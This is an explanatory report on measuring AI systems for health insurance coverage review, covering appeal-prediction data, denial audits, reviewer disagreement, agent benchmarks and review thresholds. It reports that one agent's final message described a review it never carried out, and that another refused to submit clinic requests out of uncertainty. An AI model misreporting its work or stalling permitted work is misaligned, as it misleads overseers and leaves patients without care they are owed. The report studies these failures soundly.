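Under the Affordable Care Act, a patient who loses an appeal to the insurer can ask an outside organization to decide. CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage* describes the federal version. The patient has four months to request a review, and the insurer then has five business days to hand over every document related to the denial. The patient can also submit more evidence. An examiner decides within 45 days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. The decision binds both sides, although the patient may still be able to sue.

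HealthCare.gov's *External Review* lists three kinds of decisions that qualify for external review: denials that involve medical judgment, denials that call a treatment experimental, and cancellations of coverage over allegedly false information in an application. A denial that rests only on a plain exclusion in the plan document is not on the list. External decisions can therefore provide labels for medical necessity, but they would be of little use for testing whether a system had found the right exclusion.

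### Turning appeals into test cases

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) collects 8,311 documents containing 419 million words, including laws, government guidance, Medicare coverage rules, medical guidelines and summaries of appeals. The corpus lacks commercial insurance contracts, so a system could not use it to look up what a particular private plan covers.

Gartner also built a prediction test from 73,987 case summaries published by regulators in New York and California. A model receives a short description of a denial, with the type of insurance and the state if known. It predicts whether an external reviewer will uphold the denial or overturn it at least in part, or it labels the description insufficient.

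The summaries were written after the decision, and many reveal the outcome. To remove that information, Gartner went through 1,000 summaries by hand and marked the background information that a patient could have known before appealing. Each selection also got a score from 1 to 4 for how well it would support a prediction, and it had to state both the service and the medical condition to score 3 or more. Gartner then trained two small language models on these examples, one to extract the background information and one to judge whether it was sufficient, and ran them on the whole collection.

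The "overturned" and "upheld" labels come from real reviewers, but most of the "insufficient" labels come from a model. Gartner had not yet measured whether different people would mark the same passages or give the same scores. The extraction also leaves in some clues to the outcome. In one published example, the background still includes the reviewer's opinion that the patient received "clinically appropriate care".

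Another summary is reduced to one sentence, which states that an enrollee has requested coverage for Octagam, an antibody infusion. Nobody could make an informed prediction without a diagnosis, so the label is "insufficient", even though the reviewers overturned the denial. In practice, a system could ask the patient for the diagnosis or send the case to a person.

### How well models predict the outcome

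Reviewers upheld 5,177 of the 9,745 cases in the test set and overturned 4,393. The other 175 have insufficient descriptions. Recall and F1 in the table are macro averages, which weight the three classes equally regardless of size.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, shown two examples | 53.2% | 0.565 | 0.397 |
| LegalBERT (small) | 70.7% | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| DistilBERT | 73.3% | 0.695 | 0.727 |
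| ClinicalBERT | 74.0% | 0.688 | 0.717 |

A program that always answered "upheld" would be 53.1 percent accurate, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from July 2024 and, unlike the other three, was not trained on these cases, so its score is a poor guide to the accuracy of current language models. Better models' accuracy would also be limited, because the outcome often depends on medical records that the reviewer saw but the description leaves out.

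Gartner doesn't give scores for each class, but the averages can be used to estimate recall for the smallest class, insufficient descriptions. These make up less than 2 percent of the cases, so they hardly affect accuracy, but they account for a third of the macro recall. Combining the two figures with the class sizes shows that ClinicalBERT recognized between 53 and 63 percent of the insufficient descriptions. It therefore predicted an outcome for more than a third of the cases in which it should have declined.

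Gartner suggests that regulators could use such predictions to speed up the review of denials that look likely to be overturned. Patients without expert help could use the predictions to decide whether an appeal is worth the effort, provided the stakes are low. Someone who badly needs the care should ignore the prediction and find a human adviser, since a wrong prediction that the denial will be upheld could persuade them to give up.

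The paper warns against assuming that the expected outcome of an appeal is the appropriate one, because past reviewers made mistakes and may have been biased. It also advises against using the data to fully automate the review of denials. An insurer that used the model to judge appeals would repeat old decisions without examining the new patient's records.

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

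Patients and their doctors appealed few of the prior authorization denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial denials, of which 11.5 percent were appealed. The insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, at least in part. For every 1,000 denials, 885 were never appealed, and insurers reversed 93 of the 115 that were.

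The error rate depends mostly on those 885. The next table assumes that every reversal corrected a wrongful denial and that every denial the insurer upheld was correct.

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrongful | Wrongful denials among the 885 | Wrongful denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 |
| 5% | 44 | 137 |
| 50% | 443 | 536 |
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 714 | 807 |

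All four rows are compatible with the published figures. The last row is probably too high, since people have more reason to appeal when their case is strong. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

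A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. Medicare Advantage insurers must send every denial they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers a plan's quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial before that stage, particularly if it expects few appeals.

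External reviewers see an even smaller share of refusals. HealthCare.gov plans refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and KFF counted about 263,000 appeals to insurers and at least 5,881 to external reviewers. That is roughly one external appeal for every 14,000 refused claims.

### An audit that sampled denials at random

To avoid the selection problem, HHS OIG drew a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Its auditors obtained lists of all the denials, about 283,000, that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. They drew 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals of payment, then excluded 70, such as duplicate claims, that were not real coverage decisions or fell outside the study.

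Coding experts compared each remaining case with the rules the insurer had cited. When a case depended on medical necessity, a physician also read the records. If that physician thought the care unnecessary, the denial normally counted as correct. For the care to count as necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree, and a coding expert then checked Medicare's other rules. This made it harder to classify a denial as wrongful than as correct, so the results may somewhat understate wrongful denials.

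| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Wrongful denials | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95 percent interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Wrongful denials that the insurer reversed within three months, as a share of all denials | 2.8% | 6.3% |

An earlier HHS OIG report found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials appealed between 2014 and 2016. The random sample suggests a far lower error rate than that, but also that appeals leave most errors uncorrected. After three months, about four in five of the sample's wrongful prior authorization denials still stood, although the insurers had reversed every one that someone appealed.

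The audit also found faults that affected more than one claim. One insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider look out-of-network. The insurer then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. Testing a system against past decisions would not have exposed this fault, because those decisions contained the same mistake.

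AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the audit misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). If 5 percent of requests are denied and 13.3 percent of those denials are wrongful, about 0.7 percent of all requests end in a wrongful denial. That is the risk for someone making a request, but once a patient has been denied, the chance that the denial was wrongful is 13.3 percent. Neither figure measures the insurers' overall accuracy, because the auditors did not sample approvals.

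In several cases, HHS OIG also could not tell whether a denial was wrongful, because CMS's guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague to show whether CMS would have allowed it. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria since the 2024 plan year wherever those criteria are fully established. Anyone who reuses older decisions as labels would therefore have to check which rules applied at the time.

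The lower error rate among all denials matters for a model trained on appeals, because a smaller share of the denials it flags would be wrongful. Suppose a regulator's model flags 74 percent of wrongful denials and mistakenly flags 26 percent of correct ones. Reviewers overturned 46 percent of the appeals with sufficient descriptions in Gartner's test set. In such a group, 71 percent of the flagged denials would be wrongful. If the regulator ran the same model on all denials and 13 percent were wrongful, only about 30 percent of the flagged ones would be. The flags might still help to set priorities, but they would not justify reversing denials automatically.

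### The 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay

Two newer HHS OIG reports cover requests from June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

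| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate is far higher for skilled nursing than for the other two, but the shares of all denials that insurers reversed are fairly close. These shares would be minimum error rates if every reversal corrected a mistake. HHS OIG's concern about the skilled nursing denials is still reasonable, because an insurer that reverses 95 percent of its contested decisions gives little reason to trust the uncontested ones. The 2022 audit is a better source for an actual error rate, although its cases are now more than seven years old.

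### When qualified reviewers disagree

Three neurologists experienced in treating the condition reviewed the Octagam case. Two thought the infusion was likely to help the patient more than any standard treatment, and their view decided the appeal. The recorded outcome is simply "overturned", so a system whose decision matched the third neurologist's would be marked wrong.

Neither Gartner nor HHS OIG reports how often qualified reviewers reach different decisions on the same file. HHS OIG had a coding expert independently review some of its cases a second time, but doesn't report how often the two reviews agreed. The rehabilitation figures provide some indirect evidence of disagreement, because individual insurers overturned from 14 to 86 percent of their appealed denials. But each insurer was reviewing its own denials, for different patients, so the range could reflect different cases or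 policies as much as inconsistent judgment.

A system's score is hard to interpret unless we know how often reviewers agree with each other. Suppose each case has one right answer and every reviewer errs independently at the same rate, e. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². The table applies this formula to a system that matches a single reviewer's labels 95 percent of the time, about as well as GPT-5-mini did in the Optum test.

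| Agreement between two reviewers | Labels that are wrong | Score of a perfect system | True error rate of a system that scores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 4.0–6.0% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 0.3–10.3% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 6.3–16.3% |

If reviewers agree 98 percent of the time, the 95 percent score is a fairly good measure of the system's accuracy. At 90 percent agreement, the system could be nearly perfect or wrong in one case out of ten. At 80 percent agreement, a score of 95 percent is a bad sign, because 11.3 percent of the labels are wrong and the system differs from the label in only 5 percent of cases. It must therefore be repeating the reviewer's mistakes in at least 6.3 percent of cases.

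Real reviewers' errors are not fully independent. Two employees who apply the X-ray rule would always agree on the MRI, and both would be wrong under Medicare's rules. High agreement among an insurer's own staff is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than the same agreement among people trained elsewhere.

Using more reviewers per case improves the labels. If each of three reviewers errs independently in 11.3 percent of cases, their majority decision is wrong in 3.5 percent. Three reviewers triple the cost of labeling, but an insurer could start by having two outside reviewers separately label the same few hundred cases, including approvals and denials that nobody appealed. It could then publish how often the reviewers agreed alongside the system's score, and use the cases on which they disagreed to identify which kinds of request the software should leave to a person.

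## χ-Bench: AI agents doing an insurer's review from start to finish

Finding the clause for a code or predicting an appeal takes a single answer, but a real insurer's review has many steps. The insurer has to log the request, find the right policy, compare it with the patient's records, pass difficult cases to a physician and send a letter. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do all of this without human help. An agent is a language model that does a task by operating software, in this case for up to 30 minutes.

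The benchmark simulates a clinic and an insurer. It has 75 tasks: 25 insurer reviews, 25 in which a clinic prepares requests for prior authorization, and 25 in which a nurse contacts high-risk patients. The agents operate 20 simulated applications and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents, including anonymized policies from real institutions. Actava AI, the company that released the benchmark, announced it in May 2026 in a press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). The patients are synthetic, although the release calls the tasks "real clinical cases".

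To create a case, the researchers picked an outcome and had Claude Opus 4.7 write medical records that led to it. A person then worked through the case in the simulated software, and a panel of at least one healthcare worker and five of the authors reviewed it. The expert label therefore comes partly from how the case was written, so there is probably less room for disagreement than with a real patient's file. The panel recorded only whether it accepted each case, not how often its members agreed.

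### One request, from intake to letter

A full insurer review starts with intake and triage, where the agent logs the request and routes it. The agent then looks up the policy for the procedure and, in the role of a nurse, compares the policy's criteria with the patient's records. A nurse can approve the request, put it on hold for more information or pass it to a physician. The physician can call the requesting doctor before deciding, a step known to insurers as a peer-to-peer review. Finally, the software runs 12 checks on the decision, and the agent sends a letter.

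One task concerns a 52-year-old man who has been sleepy during the day for 18 months and sometimes stops breathing in his sleep. His doctor has requested an overnight sleep study in a laboratory, CPT code 95810. Intake and triage are already complete, so the agent starts as the nurse. It has to find the right policy, evaluate nine criteria, and name the policy section and the evidence for each. One criterion requires symptoms lasting at least 30 days, which a note from the patient's primary care doctor confirms. Another requires a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness questionnaire, and the patient scored 14. The correct decision is to approve the study.

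Another task starts after the insurer has decided to deny a CT scan with a "virtual endoscopy", a computer reconstruction of the upper digestive tract. Kimi K2.6 read the earlier nurse and physician reviews and found that the policy classifies the technique as unproven. In a simulated call, the requesting doctor conceded that nobody had tried an ordinary endoscopy under sedation. Kimi K2.6 upheld the denial and sent letters explaining how to appeal.

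The agent plays both the nurse and the physician, so a case passed to the physician does not go to a person. χ-Bench therefore tests full automation of the review, including denials.

### What a pass means

Software first checks the case's final status, routing, completed forms and letter, and checks whether the agent changed any other patient's case. Claude Opus 4.7 then judges whether the agent cited the right policy sections and whether its reasoning supports the decision. An attempt passes only if every check succeeds, so an agent that correctly approves the sleep study but leaves out a required citation fails.

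Pass rates therefore don't measure how often agents make the correct coverage decision, a figure Chen and colleagues don't report. The pass rates also can't be compared with the 94 percent of codes that GPT-5-mini got right in the Optum test. An agent that denied every request would reach the correct outcome in 10 of the 25 insurer tasks but would probably pass few of them, because it would have no valid reasons to give.

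An AI agent can reach the required outcomes and still break procedural rules. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a benchmark of 47 simulated cases about helping patients obtain care, 28 percent of the attempts that reached all the required outcomes broke a procedural rule, such as the requirement to get the patient's consent first. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6 percent of its attempts but passed every check in 52.5 percent.

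### Insurer-side results

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. Each combination tried every task three times. These are some of the results on the 25 insurer tasks:

| Model and agent software | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
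| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 34.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1, Hermes | 34.7% | 44.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 32.0% | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 17.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 6.7% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 passed almost the same number of tasks at least once, 11 and 12. But Opus 4.6 passed ten tasks on all three attempts, and GPT-5.5 only three. This difference would matter a lot to an insurer. If the ten tasks had something recognizable in common, the insurer could automate that kind of request and leave the rest to people. One success by GPT-5.5 is much weaker evidence that it will pass the same task again. With only 25 tasks, Opus 4.6's pass rate of 41.3 percent is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way.

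Pass rates also varied widely with the correct outcome. Averaged over all 30 combinations, agents passed about 31 percent of attempts when the request should be approved, 17 percent when it should be denied, and only 3 percent when it should be put on hold for more information. There are just five tasks of this last kind, and an agent could fail them for reasons other than overlooking missing evidence. The result still matters because a system has to recognize that evidence is missing before it can escalate the right cases.

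Agents also did worse on longer policies, passing 28 percent of tasks with five or fewer criteria and 6 percent of those with ten or more. Peer-to-peer calls were the easiest starting point in the paper's figures, with agents passing more than half of those attempts, although Chen and colleagues describe them as the hardest. The earlier reviews are already in the file by the time of the call, which probably helps.

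### Newer models

More recent models have not clearly done better. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, includes χ-Bench scores for 22 models. Across all 75 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 25.3 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 22.2 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passed 16.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 28.0 percent in the original test. The two tests may have used different settings, and *InclusionMed* does not give separate scores for the insurer tasks.

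*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) reports scores on the insurer tasks, mostly from one attempt per task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 2 of the 25 tasks alone and 4 with a general procedure added to its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 alone and 8 with the procedure. The researchers then gave the agents a checklist for each case, drawn from the case's policy and published standards but not from the answer key. With checklists, Opus 4.8 passed about 39 percent of single attempts and Opus 5 passed 9 of 25 tasks.

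These models are much better than their predecessors at many other long tasks, so the low scores may partly reflect the benchmark's particular requirements for forms, routing and citations. The improvement with checklists fits that explanation, because a checklist mainly lists what a finished case must contain. To get the same improvement, an insurer would need a reliable way to produce a checklist for every request.

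### Why insurer reviews failed

Chen and colleagues sorted all failed attempts by cause. The 1,831 failures on insurer tasks, across all 30 combinations, divide as follows:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misapplied criteria: the agent saw the relevant facts but judged them wrongly | 31% |
| Skipped or unfinished steps | 22% |
| Faulty use of the software tools | 18% |
| Misread policy text | 17% |
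| Abstaining or getting stuck, including running out of time | 11% |
| Fault in the test system | 2% |

In the sleep study case, an agent would have misread the policy if it took the minimum questionnaire score to be 15, and misapplied it if it knew the minimum was 10 but used an outdated questionnaire. Together, these two causes account for almost half of the insurer failures. The published division between them is rough because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote summaries of the failures and simple keyword rules then sorted many of them. A summary containing a word such as "policy" or "wording" could count as a misreading.

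The agents had often read the relevant evidence before making these mistakes, so better access to it would not fix all of them. Johnson and Naimi tried eight remedies on insurer tasks, including longer reasoning, worked examples and debate between agents. None turned a failure into a pass, and some made agents fail tasks they had passed before.

The tool failures are less informative because many came from one agent program, DeepAgents, that shuts down after a single malformed command. An insurer could avoid those failures by using different software.

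A skipped step can be hard to notice. In a cataract surgery case, Grok 4.3 described the routing, the nurse's review and the physician's approval, but it had not used any tools. If an insurer kept only the agent's final message, its audit record would describe a review that never took place. The record should therefore come from the software's log of what the agent did.

### The handbook and the cost of caution

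The researchers reran GPT-5.5 with parts of the handbook removed. Without the operations handbook, which explains how to process a case, the model's pass rate on insurer tasks fell from 32.0 to 17.3 percent. Removing the medical library, which contains the clinical policies, made little difference. Passing seems to have depended more on knowing the procedure than on having the medical policies, which is another reason not to treat the pass rate as a measure of medical judgment.

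On the clinic side, removing both parts gave slightly better results than removing only one. With one part left, GPT-5.5 checked the case exhaustively and sometimes refused to submit the request when it was uncertain. With neither, it submitted the request and often passed. In a real clinic, each refusal would have left a patient waiting for an authorization that nobody had requested.

That caution was also poorly targeted. Across all 30 combinations, agents passed 38 percent of attempts on clinic tasks where they should have submitted the request, but only about 2 percent where they should have obtained missing documents or evidence first. In the latter cases, the agent should identify what is missing and ask the doctor for it. If it stops instead, the case may sit unnoticed unless the software alerts someone.

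Still, χ-Bench counts an agent's refusal to decide a case and a wrongful denial as equal failures. The refusal would usually do much less harm at an insurer with staff ready to take over. A fairer score for such an insurer would separate cases the agent handed over with a clear reason from cases it abandoned or decided wrongly.

### Several cases, and two agents

In another experiment, agents received all 25 tasks of one type in a single session. GPT-5.5's pass rate on insurer tasks fell from 32.0 to 2.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.3 to 1.3 percent. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once and left most unfinished. An insurer can avoid this problem by starting a new session for each request.

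Interaction between a clinic and an insurer is harder to avoid. χ-Bench paired two GPT-5.5 agents on 23 tasks, one preparing the request and the other reviewing it. The clinic agent had passed 30.4 percent of these tasks alone, but the pair passed none. Most attempts stopped before the insurer's agent had completed the physician's decision. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call. The agents requested none of these calls but held two that were not required.

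The score fell to zero partly because the test was stricter, since both agents had to pass every check. If each agent had passed about 30 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would have passed on only about two of the 23 tasks. The insurer's agent also had to handle each request from the beginning, while 20 of the 25 separate insurer tasks start partway through.

### The automated judge and the human comparison

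The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, belongs to the same model family as the highest-scoring agent. To check its judgments, a healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark assessed nine attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, three of them on insurer tasks. The worker agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 individual checks and on the overall result of eight of the nine attempts. This is encouraging, but nine attempts by one agent are too few to rule out bias.

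The researchers also had GLM-5.2, a model from a different company, judge three of the combinations again. Claude Opus 4.6's score on all 75 tasks fell from 28.0 to 21.8 percent, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9 percent. Claude's lead shrank from about seven points to about one, so the ranking of the best agents depends heavily on the judge.

χ-Bench has no full human baseline. One healthcare worker attempted 15 tasks and passed 13, including four of the five insurer tasks, which suggests that most of the tasks are reasonable. But on six of the 25 insurer tasks, no agent passed in any of 90 attempts. Those six could be unusually difficult or have a faulty answer key. If several experienced reviewers attempted all 25, starting with those six, the results would help to settle which it is and show how often qualified people pass the same checks.

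## Setting the review threshold: a test on clinical audits

In χ-Bench, an agent that hands a case to a person fails the task. An insurer with reviewers on staff cares instead about how accurate the agent and the reviewers are together, and how many cases the reviewers have to read. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both for 16 combinations of a model and agent software. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), is a form of selective prediction, in which a system decides only the cases above a threshold.

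### The 750 cases

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of clinical audits, not coverage decisions. Each case asks a question about one patient's past hospital care, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, finds the clinical standard that applies, and answers "yes", "no" or "indeterminate". If it answers "indeterminate", it must specify whether the case lacks data or is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage. The benchmark has 25 questions with 30 patients each, all from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real, de-identified records from one academic medical center.

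An insurer's nurse does similar work when comparing a patient's records with clinical criteria, so an insurer could use the same method to set a threshold. It could not reuse the error rates from the audits, because they involve no plan document or payment decision.

Most of the labels come from AI models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every case using the detailed scoring rules, and the majority answer became the label. Clinicians decided the 11 cases on which all three models differed. Clinicians also checked a sample of the labels and agreed with all 46 unanimous ones, but with only 18 of the 24 that rested on a two-to-one vote. If a quarter of all 183 two-to-one labels are wrong, as in the sample, then about 6 percent of the 750 labels are wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the systems tested, so the labels may favor them.

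### Choosing a threshold and then testing it

The READY procedure has five steps:

1. Define success. In the main test, the agent's verdict had to match the label exactly.
2. Set a target for the combined accuracy of agent and reviewers. The main comparison uses 76 percent.
3. On half of the cases, find the threshold that meets the target with the least review. The researchers added a safety margin of 5 points, so combined accuracy had to reach 81 percent at this stage.
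4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Apply it to the other half. The system passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is at least 76 percent.

Combined accuracy is an average of the agent's accuracy and the reviewers' accuracy, weighted by how many cases each decides:

combined accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the automated share, a is the agent's accuracy on the automated cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest.

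A threshold chosen for its good results on one set of cases owes those results partly to luck, so it must be tested on the second half of the cases. GLM-5.2's threshold met the 81 percent requirement on the first 375 cases. It failed on the other 375, where its combined accuracy was 76.2 percent and the lower end of the interval was 72.5 percent. The researchers repeated the procedure for 31 targets. With the safety margin, 95 percent of the chosen thresholds passed the second test, compared with 46 percent without it.

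If an insurer's system fails the test, the insurer needs new cases to test an adjusted threshold. Adjusting the threshold until the system passes on the same cases would turn them into more practice cases.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to meet the same target.

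| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on automated cases, second half | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| Combined accuracy, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower end of the interval | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The accuracy on automated cases follows from the formula and the study's assumption that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time. For Sonnet 5 it is 83.7 percent, since 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856.

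The difference in review arises because Sonnet 5's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's does. A threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same system, the right answer has the higher confidence about 68 percent of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60 percent for GPT-5.4, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-5.4's threshold therefore has to send more correct answers to review to catch the same number of mistakes.

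The two models were nearly tied in accuracy only on the first half of the cases. The study's breakdown by verdict implies that on the second half, Sonnet 5 alone was right about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 69 percent. The researchers had already fixed both thresholds by then, so the extra review for GPT-5.4 still comes mainly from its weaker ranking. But Sonnet 5's combined accuracy was higher partly because its answers were better.

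Some systems had few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across all 750 cases. None of the cutoffs met the requirement, so it had to send every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers best of all 16 systems but still had to send 61.9 percent of cases to review, because the closest workable cutoff overshot the target by 11 points. An insurer comparing systems should therefore look at several targets.

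The results also depend on what counts as success. For each question, the benchmark lists forbidden shortcuts, such as inferring that something happened from an administrative code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict reached by such a shortcut as a failure, the share of cases needing review rose to 46.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5, and the gap between the two models halved. For two Gemini Flash models, the share rose from about 38 percent to 100 percent. An insurer that has to justify each denial should use the stricter definition.

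The study dates from September 2026 and does not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### What the reviewers contribute

Nobody reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would decide 90 percent of them correctly, so sending every case to a reviewer would give a combined accuracy of 90 percent. No system was that accurate on the cases it decided itself at any threshold in the study, so automation saved labor but lowered combined accuracy. To reach a target of 85 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of cases to reviewers, so automation saved very little labor.

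An accuracy of 90 percent for human reviewers may be realistic overall. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, two clinicians separately judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80 percent of them. If their errors were independent, each was right about 89 percent of the time. But reviewers may be less accurate on cases that fall below a threshold, which are likely to be harder than average. The clinicians disagreed with each other more often when the AI models had also disagreed.

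Chatrath and colleagues reran the analysis assuming less accurate reviewers. If reviewers were right 80 percent of the time, they would need to review 68.8 percent of GPT-5.4's cases, 41.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, and every case from nine of the 16 systems. An insurer can measure its own reviewers' accuracy by having a panel decide a sample of escalated cases again and comparing the results. The sample should come from reviewers' ordinary work, since people who see the software's answer, or have little time, may be less accurate than they are in a test.

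### What a mistake costs

An accuracy target treats a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval as equally bad. An insurer can instead compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of preventing it. Let q be the chance that the software's proposed decision is right, L the cost if it is wrong, and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, automating the decision costs (1 − q) × L on average and reviewing it costs c. The insurer should therefore automate only if

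(1 − q) × L < c, or equivalently q > 1 − c ÷ L

Suppose that a review costs $25, a wrongful approval $400 and a wrongful denial $5,000. These figures are only illustrative.

- For a proposed approval, the required confidence is 1 − 25 ÷ 400, or 93.75 percent.
- For a proposed denial, it is 1 − 25 ÷ 5,000, or 99.5 percent.

Approvals and denials therefore need separate thresholds. If both used 93.75 percent, the software could issue a denial with a 6 percent chance of being wrong, which would save a $25 review but carry an expected loss of $300. If both used 99.5 percent, the insurer would spend $25 to review an approval with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, where the expected loss is only $4. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives the general result that one shared threshold cannot reflect unequal error costs.

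None of the systems in READY reached 90 percent accuracy on its automated cases, so no cutoff on stated confidence would have picked out a group of cases that met either threshold, 93.75 or 99.5 percent accuracy.

The cost of a reviewer's time is fairly easy to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplied the time reviewers spent by their hourly pay. A review also delays the decision. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assigns no cost when a system declines to judge a scientific claim, but that would be wrong when a patient is waiting for surgery. If the delay does $50 of harm, a review costs $75 in total, and the threshold for automatic approval of the surgery falls to 81.25 percent.

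The cost of a wrongful denial is much harder to set, because most of the harm falls on the patient. An insurer that counted only its own expense for handling an appeal, say $100, would set its threshold for denials at 75 percent instead of 99.5. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends setting such costs through a documented process. If an insurer did this, a regulator could check whether it had counted the patient's losses.

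### Reviewers who make mistakes

The same paper extends the cost rule to reviewers who are wrong with probability r. Review is then worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c ÷ L. But this formula assumes that a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the software's, which isn't true of coverage decisions. A wrong approval by the software costs $400, but a reviewer who overrules a correct approval causes a wrongful denial, which costs $5,000.

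Let M be the cost of the opposite mistake. If the reviewer is equally likely to err on covered and uncovered services, then

expected cost of review = c + r × [(1 − q) × L + q × M]

Setting this equal to (1 − q) × L gives the confidence above which automation is cheaper.

| Reviewer's error rate | Threshold for approvals | Threshold for denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.75% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
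| 5% | 56.3% | 99.1% |

The threshold for denials hardly changes, but the threshold for approvals drops sharply. If a proposed approval is 80 percent likely to be right, approving it automatically has an expected cost of $80. Sending it to a reviewer with a 5 percent error rate has an expected cost of $229, of which $200 comes from the risk that the reviewer refuses a service the plan covers. With these costs, an insurer does better to let the software approve fairly freely and have a person review nearly every denial. If the reviewer never refused a covered service, a much higher threshold for approvals would be justified.

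### A threshold that automates 3 percent of cases

A high threshold can leave very little for the software to decide. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested thresholds on 10,000 hospital stays, also from MIMIC-IV:

| Threshold | Automated share | Accuracy on automated cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

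At a threshold of 0.8, the software handles about 300 of the 10,000 stays and gets about 21 of them wrong. Reviewers handle the other 97 percent of stays.

Doku presents the experiment as sorting cases for prior authorization, but the software assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways, which are groups of similar cases that an algorithm had found in the records. It did not predict whether an insurer would approve or deny coverage. Doku suggests that the scores could support a rule such as automatic approval above 0.8. The experiment does not justify such a rule, because the right pathway does not establish that the plan covers the care or that the patient meets the criteria.

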